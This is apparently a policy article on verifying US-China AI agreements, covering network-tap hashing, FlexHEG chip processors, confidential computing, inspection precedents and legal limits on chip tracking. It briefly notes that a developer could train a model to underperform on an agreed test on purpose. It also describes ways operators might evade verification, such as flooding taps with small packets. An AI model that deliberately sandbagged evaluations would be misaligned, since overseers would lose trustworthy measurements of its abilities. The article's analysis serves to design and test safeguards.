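The taps also depend on physical security. Inspectors would have to monitor who entered the building and what they touched, check samples of the equipment, and install sensors for unexpected radio signals or sounds. Cankaya would allow these sensors to send out only an alarm. Still, guards and sensors are probably the least private part of the scheme, because hashing can't hide what a person sees. An operator who remembered the cameras in Iraq would worry more about the guards and sensors than about the taps.

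### What the pilots have tested so far

Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system combines network taps with DiFR, a technique for checking a model's output despite variation between runs. The company is working separately on hashing, power measurement and memory wiping.

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports some results for the hashing step. The engineers tried to hash all the traffic on a link that carries 400 gigabits (about 50 gigabytes) a second. They generated traffic on one machine and captured and hashed it on another, an ordinary server with 32 processor cores.

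| Packet size | Could the server keep up? |
| --- | --- |
| 64 bytes | No |
| 512 bytes | Not quite |
| 1,500 bytes | Yes, with two of the three kinds of hash function |
| 9,000 bytes | Yes, with all three |

Small packets are harder to handle because a full link would carry almost 600 million a second at the minimum size. A specialised network processor from Nvidia did worse than the server, reaching about 162 gigabits a second with its built-in accelerator. If small packets caused a tap to drop traffic, an operator could flood it with them to hide other packets, unless the agreement treated a dropped packet as a violation.

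The small packets may matter less at the edge of a data centre. Chat services send their answers almost word by word, in packets of around 200 bytes, but Cankaya and colleagues say a typical link at the edge carries 100 gigabits a second, a quarter of the speed tested. Inside AI clusters, packets are usually larger but the links are getting faster. Some already run at 800 gigabits a second, and 1.6-terabit links have been arriving this year. Amodo's current approach would also need a separate server for every link, taking up a lot of space.

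The results show a conflict between speed and the privacy check. The two functions that kept up at 1,500 bytes both use a secret key, and only someone with the key can compute the hash. Amodo Design sees this as a possible advantage, because it would limit the operator's ability to forge records. But the operator is supposed to recompute the hashes to confirm that no secrets are leaving, and it can't do that without the key. If it had the key, it might be able to construct false records with matching hashes, because these functions aren't designed to resist someone who has the key. BLAKE3, the tested function that needs no key, kept up only at 9,000 bytes. Faster hardware may solve this, and Amodo plans to try custom circuits next.

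Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to test something different, whether the tools survive an attack. The first set-up adds verification tools to two servers with eight H100 chips each and tests three claims, including one about where the computing takes place. A red team, a group whose job is to break the system, attacks it while it runs real work. The research institute that hosts the servers decides how to attack, and Lucid doesn't see the test plan in advance. The two sides agree on publication rules before testing starts, and the results are published even if the tools fail.

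This is a good way to run such a test, because a company that sells verification tools has a reason to choose easy attacks and keep quiet about failures, and Lucid has given up both options. According to Amodo's article, which covers both projects, the government pays for the red team. The article includes no results from the attacks or from the H200 system.

A test with sixteen chips can show that a tool can fail, but not how often it would raise false alarms among 100,000 chips or whether it would hold up against an intelligence agency that had years to prepare.

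### FlexHEG, a checker beside each chip

FlexHEG would put the check next to the AI chip instead of at the edge of the building. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a second chip called a guarantee processor sits in a sealed case with the AI chip, and all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through it. The guarantee processor can encrypt the data and sign statements about the AI chip's work. If someone opens the case, the device wipes its private key.

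The processors on many chips can exchange signed messages and combine their records into a single claim. For example, the owner of 10,000 chips could prove that they had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without giving the exact amount. Other possible claims include:

- no model above a certain size has ever been trained on these chips;
- a model scored above or below a certain level on an agreed test;
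- a model will run only on approved chips, with its safeguards switched on.

The first claim covers work whose results never leave the building, which is a large advantage over taps. The second is only as reliable as the test, and Petrie and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to do badly on it on purpose. They add that checking for this without seeing private details would be very hard.

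In the verification-only version, the processor only signs statements. If an owner refused to show a statement, the processor would keep working, and the verifier would have to decide what the refusal meant. In the enforcing version, the processor also blocks any work that breaks its rules. For example, it might stop a large training run unless the developer had included certain safety tests.

A verification-only flexHEG can use the same hardware as one that can also block, because only the firmware differs. Its processor sits in the path of all the chip's data, so it has the physical means to stop the chip, and a later update could add blocking rules. A buyer who accepted the verification-only version would therefore be relying on a promise about its firmware.

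A designer could turn that promise into a physical limit by giving the processor only a copy of the chip's traffic and no way to interrupt it. The processor could still sign statements about what it had recorded. But it could not provide protections that require it to be in the traffic's path, such as encrypting a model so that it can run only on approved chips.

The buyer also has to trust the people who made the device. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security chips are good enough, partly because their makers design against weaker attackers. They suggest open-source projects such as OpenTitan as a better starting point. But a published design can still hide a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the NSA planted one in Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers. They suggest that rival states design the device together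 and justify each choice to one another. They worry most about the sealed case, because engineers can prove much less about a physical barrier than about software.

### Two routes to verifiable confidential computing

In their Oxford Martin report, Harack and colleagues start from an ideal they call verifiable confidential computing, in which computers would keep all of an owner's data private while letting the owner prove that every computation had followed the rules. No real system will be perfect, but they describe two ways to get close.

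Both have the same structure. The owner's machines produce cryptographic commitments, which are in effect hashes, and a neutral data centre under joint control later checks the real data against them. The two sides also inspect the hardware in the ordinary data centres and keep monitoring it.

The routes differ in what produces the commitments.

**Existing chips.** The first route uses the attestation and confidential computing that some leading AI chips already offer. The FAR.AI talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains that ordinary processors and network chips can also attest to their identity. This route could quickly cover an important part of the world's AI computing. But China would have to trust Nvidia's keys, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Researchers also broke such protections in 2025.

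**Network equipment.** The second route adds devices to the data centre's network that make commitments about all its traffic. Cankaya's scheme builds on this idea. It doesn't need a trustworthy AI chip, but Harack and colleagues say the cost, difficulty and time needed at full scale are still unclear.

The two routes could run side by side, so that a cheat would have to beat both. If a cheat had a 10% chance of beating each and the chances were independent, its chance of beating both would be 1%. In practice, the routes would share the neutral data centre and its guards, and a weakness in either could defeat both.

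This approach is also riskier for the owner than Cankaya's audit room because it uses a neutral data centre. In Cankaya's scheme, confidential data never leaves the owner's building, even in encrypted form. A neutral data centre would receive models and training data from several states, which would make it one of the most valuable spying targets in the world. Harack and colleagues note that its location could affect whether states accept a deal and how they view the risk of one side leaving. If the host country left, the other states would want to know what had happened to their data.

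The audit room also carries risk, because the verifier's programmable computers process the owner's weights and customer data there. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room might hold only about three racks of equipment, which is much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

Secret tests create another problem for both arrangements, because an owner can't tell whether they check for dangerous abilities or something else. Limiting the result to pass or fail helps a great deal. Harack and colleagues also propose research on ways to show that a secret test does what its author claims, though they accept that this may never work perfectly.

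### Which risks disappear and which change hands

| Design | What it can reveal | Can it stop chips? | Who could widen its scope | How to replace it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash and recompute | Some traffic patterns and the audit results; more if the audit room leaks | No, but a gateway could cut the outside connection | Both sides together, if both must approve the audit software | Swap the taps and audit computers |
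| FlexHEG, verification-only | The claims that the owner signs | Not as configured, but new firmware could change this | Whoever signs the firmware | Update the firmware or replace the chip |
| FlexHEG, enforcing | The same claims, and perhaps which rules apply | Yes | Whoever sets the rules | Update the firmware or replace the chip |
| Confidential computing with a neutral data centre | The test results; all submitted data if the centre's security fails | Not by itself | The chipmaker, or whoever approves the tests | Update the firmware or replace the chip |
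| Network commitments with a neutral data centre | The test results; all submitted data if the centre's security fails | Not if the devices only copy traffic | Whoever approves the tests | Swap the network devices; the centre is harder to move |

Physical limits work best against remote disabling. A splitter can't stop a chip, no matter who controls it. The gateway is riskier because all the traffic passes through it, so whoever ran it could cut off the data centre's customers while the chips kept working. The data centre's operator could perhaps run the gateway, because both sides can check what it sends out. A flexHEG device keeps the power to disable chips, and the people who control its firmware decide whether anyone uses that power.

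Baker and colleagues suggest that when a verification tool is also an enforcement tool, several parties should have to approve any enforcement. This safeguard has the same weaknesses as joint keys for licences.

These designs greatly reduce the risk of surveillance but don't remove it. Hashes reveal nothing about the content of a message, and an operator can watch everything that leaves by the monitored channel. The hashes could still show how much traffic crosses the boundary and when, unless the operator pads it to a constant rate. A deliberate wrong answer from the verifier's audit computer would also leak one bit of information, because it would stop the audit. Cankaya would therefore limit such faults.

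A more serious worry is that a dishonest verifier could cause mismatches to get extra data, since investigating a mismatch will probably require more data than a routine check. A third party's computer in the audit room would help show who was at fault, if both sides trusted the third party.

None of these designs removes the risk that somebody will use the same evidence to answer new questions. Cankaya wants the audit room to be programmable, so that verifiers can test for new rules and re-examine old records with better software. This would catch cheats who had prepared only for the original tests. But a system that records enough to identify every computation can check almost any rule, including ones the operator never expected, so its checks stay narrow only if the audit software is not expanded.

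Joint approval prevents the verifier from changing that software alone. The operator could also prevent new questions about old work by deleting its records, because the verifier holds only hashes, which are useless without the original data. If the agreement set a deletion date, past records would then be safe even from a verifier that later broke its word. Deleting records before that date would count as a failed check.

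These protections are much stronger between equals than between a seller and a dependent buyer. If China refused a new test, the United States would have to negotiate. A neocloud in Malaysia that needed Nvidia's chips would find it much harder to refuse, as the rapid spread of Fleet Intelligence suggests. Washington could require foreign companies to install taps and answer whatever questions it chose, and it could broaden those questions without breaking any technical safeguard. Even then, a buyer would reveal less than it does by sending detailed activity data to Nvidia's cloud, so narrow designs may do more good in export enforcement than their inventors intended.

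The designs also differ in how easily one state can impose them before an agreement. A chipmaker's government can put flexHEG or stronger confidential computing into every chip before export. Taps need access to the building and an operator who stores records and answers challenges. For anyone worried about coercion, this is a strong reason to develop taps first.

Hash and recompute could reduce distrust too, because neither side would have to prove that its chips contain no hidden functions, which is what the *People's Daily* demanded of Nvidia. But both sides would still have to trust the guards, and they would need a way to tell a real hardware fault from a false claim of one.

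Lock-in depends mostly on where the complex parts go. Cankaya would keep the taps simple and impossible to reprogram, and would put all the complex software in the audit room. A flaw in that software would then affect a few racks of computers that both sides could replace within weeks or months, whereas fixing a flaw in a tap would mean swapping the device. FlexHEG instead seals its most complex parts in with the chip.

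## Which rules and institutions could keep the tools to their purpose?

Good engineering can limit what a verification tool records, but people still decide which questions it answers, who sees the results and when the rules change. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may block a scheme before technical limits do. It also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Rivals could settle some of these matters by designing tools together, sharing control of the equipment and passing laws on its use. Much of this could start without a treaty, but governments could then abandon it more easily.

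### Designing the tools together

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). In it, twelve researchers from China, the United States and Europe explore how the US and China could turn broad aims for AI into specific claims that someone can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. An inspection would be an example of the first, a chip's signed statement of the second, and a jointly run data centre of the third.

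The paper also considers how China and the United States could do research that both would trust. It doesn't present any arrangement as ready, because the mechanisms vary in maturity. Finding ones that both sides accept will take more research and testing, according to the paper, and public authorities and industry will have to take part. The paper commits no government to anything, but it shows Chinese and American scholars working from the same description of the problem.

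Joint research has its own dangers, since it gives each country access to the other's engineers and perhaps its hardware. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, weighed four risks for several kinds of AI safety work. This is how they see verification research:

| Risk | Why it may be low | Where it remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
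| Making AI more capable everywhere | Proving how much computing a training run used doesn't improve the model | Mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour could uncover properties its developer didn't know about |
| Helping the rival more than oneself | The two sides can check only claims that both already know about | The same proofs could help one side more |
| Exposing secrets | Some tools work without details of the AI chip | On-chip mechanisms may need deep knowledge of the hardware, and inspectors may notice a site's security systems |
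| Giving the rival a chance to do harm | Open publication and rewards for finding flaws make sabotage easier to discover | A state could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier on verification research and shared safety protocols than on shared infrastructure or methods for testing models. Cooperation on testing is harder partly because a technique that draws out a model's best performance on a dangerous task can also make the model more useful for that task. The aims of the dialogue between Washington and Beijing, as listed in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, include testing methods but not verification research, so by that ranking the two governments have started with the harder subject.

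The ranking is a reasoned judgement, and it covers only the research, not what a government might later do with a finished tool. It suggests which tools rivals should work on first. Engineers could develop a network tap together without learning much about Nvidia's or Huawei's chips, whereas joint work on an on-chip mechanism would require each company to reveal a lot about its chips.

Publishing the work openly would make hidden flaws easier to find. It might also make it simpler for American researchers to comply with export controls, which they have to check before sharing their work and which treat published research more leniently. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that such research could guide evaders and that someone could use the mechanisms for harm.

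Sharing a tool's design can be safer than sharing the tool itself. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent people from detonating nuclear weapons without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both countries wanted fewer accidents and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The Soviet Union could build its own devices and keep its own codes, so sharing the designs gave the United States no way to lock Soviet weapons, whereas an exporter of chips with built-in locks would keep the power to lock them.

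### How inspectors share control

Nuclear inspectors often rely on equipment that can't restrict anything. The traditional IAEA seal is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire threaded through a container's lid. The agency photographs unique scratches inside the cap beforehand, and an inspector later sends the cap to Vienna for comparison. The owner can cut the wire at any time, but can't replace the seal without anyone noticing.

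Inspectors could use seals in the same way on network taps or on the audit room's computers. A broken seal would lead inspectors to ask questions, while a tamper mechanism might destroy an honest owner's chip after an accident. But unless a seal is electronic and reports by itself, it helps only when an inspector checks it.

Measuring instruments cause more suspicion, because the inspector worries that the host has altered them and the host worries that they record too much. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which let members fly unarmed observation flights over each other's territory, dealt with both worries. Members could use only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. The observed country could examine the aircraft before the flight or insist on providing its own.

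Leaving such details until after a treaty can lead to disputes. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors used an X-ray machine at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk to check that large containers did not hold a banned type of missile. In March 1990, almost two years after the treaty took effect, the two sides were still arguing over how to run the machine, and Soviet officials sent three missiles out without a scan. The treaty survived, but a joint trial beforehand might have prevented this dispute.

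Inspectors also need a way to enter a sensitive site without seeing everything. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows this through managed access. During a surprise inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. In return, inspectors can choose at random which buildings to enter.

Managed access would probably suit AI data centres. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools, so a host could let people in while revealing little about its models. For the same reason, a visit can't replace taps or recomputation. Managed access mainly protects the site's layout and security, and inspectors would still need agreed instruments to check the calculations.

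Some of these rules and institutions could exist before a treaty on AI. Britain held practice inspections at its own military sites while negotiators were still working on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Open Skies members made many practice flights in the almost ten years between signing the treaty and its entry into force. A government could now rehearse an inspection of its own data centre, with its intelligence officers playing hostile inspectors.

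The nuclear powers' voluntary inspections are another model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require these countries to accept IAEA inspections, but in 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear plants to the agency. He wanted to reassure countries without nuclear weapons, which feared that inspections would put only their industries at a disadvantage. China later made its own offer. Washington could likewise open some American AI data centres to foreign inspectors without waiting for Beijing. This would answer the complaint that American monitoring applies only abroad. However, a state that chooses which sites to offer can leave out the ones that matter, so such an offer would do more to build experience with inspections than to build confidence.

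Joint certification needs at least a small agreement between the two countries' laboratories, and a permanent inspectorate needs a larger one. Wasil and colleagues conclude from the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate that such a body needs strong technical expertise of its own. This would also make it less dependent on experts lent by governments, a dependence that weakened UNSCOM in Iraq. Wasil and colleagues suggest attracting members by sharing safe and useful applications of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. For a country such as Malaysia, that would be a better reason to accept inspections than the threat of losing access to chips.

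### Five legal limits

A law can protect a buyer today, while joint control takes years to arrange. But the government that adopted the law can usually repeal it.

| Limit | Who could adopt it alone | How it could end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose limitation: officials may use the data only for a stated aim | Congress, the Commerce Department or a chipmaker | A new law, a new regulation or a company decision |
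| Ban on disabling functions | Congress or a chipmaker; a buyer's government could refuse such chips | A new law or policy, and perhaps a firmware update |
| Data held by a neutral body | Nobody, because someone has to agree to hold the data | The supplier stops sending data, or the host country seizes it |
| Sunset clause: the power expires on a set date | Congress or the Commerce Department | A vote or decision to renew the power |
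| Independent audit | A company or a government | The company dismisses the auditor, or the government restricts access |

A **purpose limitation** would address repurposing most directly. Congress could let officials use chip location records only to enforce export rules, but the published versions of the Chip Security Act contain no such limit. The Commerce Department could adopt the same rule sooner, but could also change the rule quickly, because export regulations are largely exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public. A promise by Nvidia would be weaker still, given how fast Fleet Intelligence stopped being voluntary.

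Even a law protecting records may fail when the pressure to use them is greatest. In 1942, Congress lifted the confidentiality of American census records for the duration of the war. The following year, the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans living in the Washington area. Those people had answered the census under a promise of secrecy and could not take their answers back. Deleting records early is safer than restricting their use, for both chip records and an operator's audit records.

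Foreign buyers also need a way to enforce the limit. In 2016, Congress gave citizens of certain allied countries the right to sue over some misuses of their personal data by US agencies. It could give foreign cloud companies a similar right to sue over misuse of chip records. A court case would take too long to stop misuse in a crisis, but the prospect of one might deter officials in ordinary times.

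A **ban on disabling functions** could cover either their use or their presence in chips. If Congress banned only their use, every chip would still contain one, and officials could start using it the day a later Congress lifted the ban. If Congress banned chips from containing them, repeal would mostly affect chips made afterwards. A ban on their presence works only if the hardware also prevents firmware updates from adding a disabling function later, so lawyers and engineers would have to write it together. Buyers could impose their own ban, but Nvidia would probably design chips to meet it only if it came from a large market such as the European Union.

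**Neutral custody** would prevent the seller's government from simply reading its own files. Dong, the Tsinghua scholar, similarly argues that developers need not be the only ones to hold records of what a model did. But a neutral organisation must keep its servers in some country, and that country's government may be able to demand the records. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain international payment records from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks, because SWIFT kept copies in the United States. Newspapers revealed this in 2006, and SWIFT later stopped storing messages between European banks in the United States.

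Choosing the organisation would be just as hard. China is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, while members of the G7 group of rich democracies have discussed an American-led coalition on AI rules. Neither would look neutral to the other side. Leaving the data with its owner and sharing only hashes would avoid much of the problem.

A **sunset clause** makes officials justify a power again after a few years. The American record is mixed. In 2008, Congress allowed intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. The power had an expiry date, but Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2015, however, Congress ended the mass collection of Americans' phone records, partly because the law used to justify it was about to expire. Voters cared about that program because it collected their own records. Foreign chip buyers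 can't vote in American elections, so Congress would probably renew chip tracking without much debate.

Engineers could make the expiry more reliable by reversing offline licensing, so that the monitoring function needs a fresh licence but the chip works without one. If both states had to sign the licence, either could end the monitoring but neither could stop the chip. A cheating state could also refuse to sign, but the other would see the refusal at once and could treat it as leaving the agreement.

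An **independent audit** could check what a monitoring company stores, who has asked for it and whether the software has changed. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers, says that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace external oversight. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers. They could also expose misuse of the tools, since an engineer at a chipmaker would probably be among the first to know about a secret new function.

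Neither country has an obvious auditor. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre has an annual budget of only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The centre also lacks independence. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put a new executive order into effect. The centre belongs to the same department that enforces chip export controls, so Beijing could hardly accept it as a neutral judge of tracking tools.

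In China, regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but outside evaluators have no continuing role inside AI companies, an analyst explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. In the United States, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees while a model is in training. His proposal concerns dangerous models, but evaluators with that access could also check whether a verification tool was collecting more than it should.

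All five limits depend on the government or company that accepts them, so none would fully reassure Beijing. A treaty isn't permanent either, but leaving one usually takes time. The United States had to give six months' notice before it left the INF Treaty in 2019. A law on chip monitoring could include a similar delay before any new use took effect, which would give buyers time to object or disconnect equipment.

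### Research now, installation later

A government could fund research now, test the tools at home, and install or switch on anything that affects a rival only when the rival does the same. Parts of this approach already have support. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and wants countries with national AI institutes to build technical capacity together. It describes this as creating option value. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI, go much further and have drafted an agreement, to be implemented in stages, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and halt dangerous research. They concede that such a system could leak secrets and that authoritarian governments could misuse it.

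Reciprocity limits what either side can lose. Suppose two countries each have 20 large data centres, and it takes two weeks to equip a pair, one in each country. If they equip one pair at a time, a country whose rival backs out has exposed at most one more data centre than the rival has. Equipping all 20 pairs this way would take 40 weeks. Equipping four pairs at a time would take ten weeks but raise the possible difference to four data centres. The countries would also have to agree on what counts as an equal step, since a small American site might hold more computing power than a large Chinese one.

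Opponents of waiting argue that a crisis may not allow those weeks. If the chance for a deal is short, tools still in a warehouse would be useless, and a requirement that both countries proceed together would let the slower one delay the other.

This objection is weaker for taps, which a government could test and store, than for on-chip mechanisms, which take years to spread. A compromise for chips would be to include only functions the owner controls, such as a protected key that signs a statement when the owner asks for one. An agreement could then require owners to hand over the signed statements.

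Each country could also run taps in its own data centres and keep the hashes at home. This would reveal nothing to other countries, and each would learn how often honest work fails a check, which would be very hard to measure during a crisis. Without that figure, according to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a cheat could blame any mismatch on a fault, or a verifier could wreck the agreement by treating every fault as cheating.

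The crisis argument also assumes that governments could act on the results, which they would currently struggle to do. Asia Society points out that the officials who can evaluate AI models mostly lack authority, and that those with authority lack the expertise. It expects even a modest arrangement, combining technical exchanges with political oversight, to take at least one to two years. The first US-China talks on AI were held in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel ended after the change of American administration.

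Even a simple warning channel between the US and China would need preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need a system requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Lee and Hedlin note that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and that bills to require this have stalled in Congress.

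Offices, laws and trained staff may take longer to put in place than the verification devices. Governments can set up these institutions early with little risk, because a reporting law or a team of inspectors can't disable anyone's chips. A government that complains about delay but has no one to receive a report is in a weak position to insist on installing hardware abroad.

Emergencies are also when leaders are most likely to ignore limits, as the census case shows. If a tool were already running in other countries' data centres, a frightened government might use it for whatever seemed urgent. Installing a tool early would therefore make it both more useful in a crisis and easier to abuse.

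### Safety without a deal

Some analysts would leave reciprocity out. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does. The two governments would still share warnings about threats and ways of testing for dangerous abilities. Scholars could handle less sensitive exchanges. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes one such exchange in March 2026, when researchers from the Safe AI Forum met colleagues at Fudan University to compare their countries' rules.

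Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now and would treat one as a bonus. He doesn't expect the two sides to trust each other's promises, but he thinks conversations between experts are useful because they show whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even if they don't prove that anyone will act. He would refuse to trade looser chip export controls for Chinese promises on safety, because he thinks half-hearted concessions would not make AI safer.

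MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, support this approach and reject any arrangement in which one side acts only because the other does. Their model is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each country had its own reasons for the policy, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it. MacCarthy and Schonander also warn against using safety talks to limit China's AI abilities, which is the purpose of export controls. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has voiced the fear that the talks would be used this way, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

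This approach would largely avoid the risks of coercion and distrust because neither country would need to install anything in the other's data centres. It also fits current American policy better than a treaty, since President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

Whether parallel work is enough depends on how much a company or government gives up by taking a safety measure. It covers measures such as testing a model for a few weeks before release, which may be worthwhile even if a rival skips the tests, because the company avoids releasing something dangerous to its own customers. It can't easily cover stopping a large training programme for six months, because a government would want proof that its rival had stopped too. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want governments to be able to take this kind of measure.

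Sheehan accepts that his approach might prove insufficient and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. Their speed would depend partly on what they had built by then. Each country could build good instruments that the other had never examined, and the other would have little reason to believe the results. Letting the other country's scientists attack published designs would reduce that problem without any deal.
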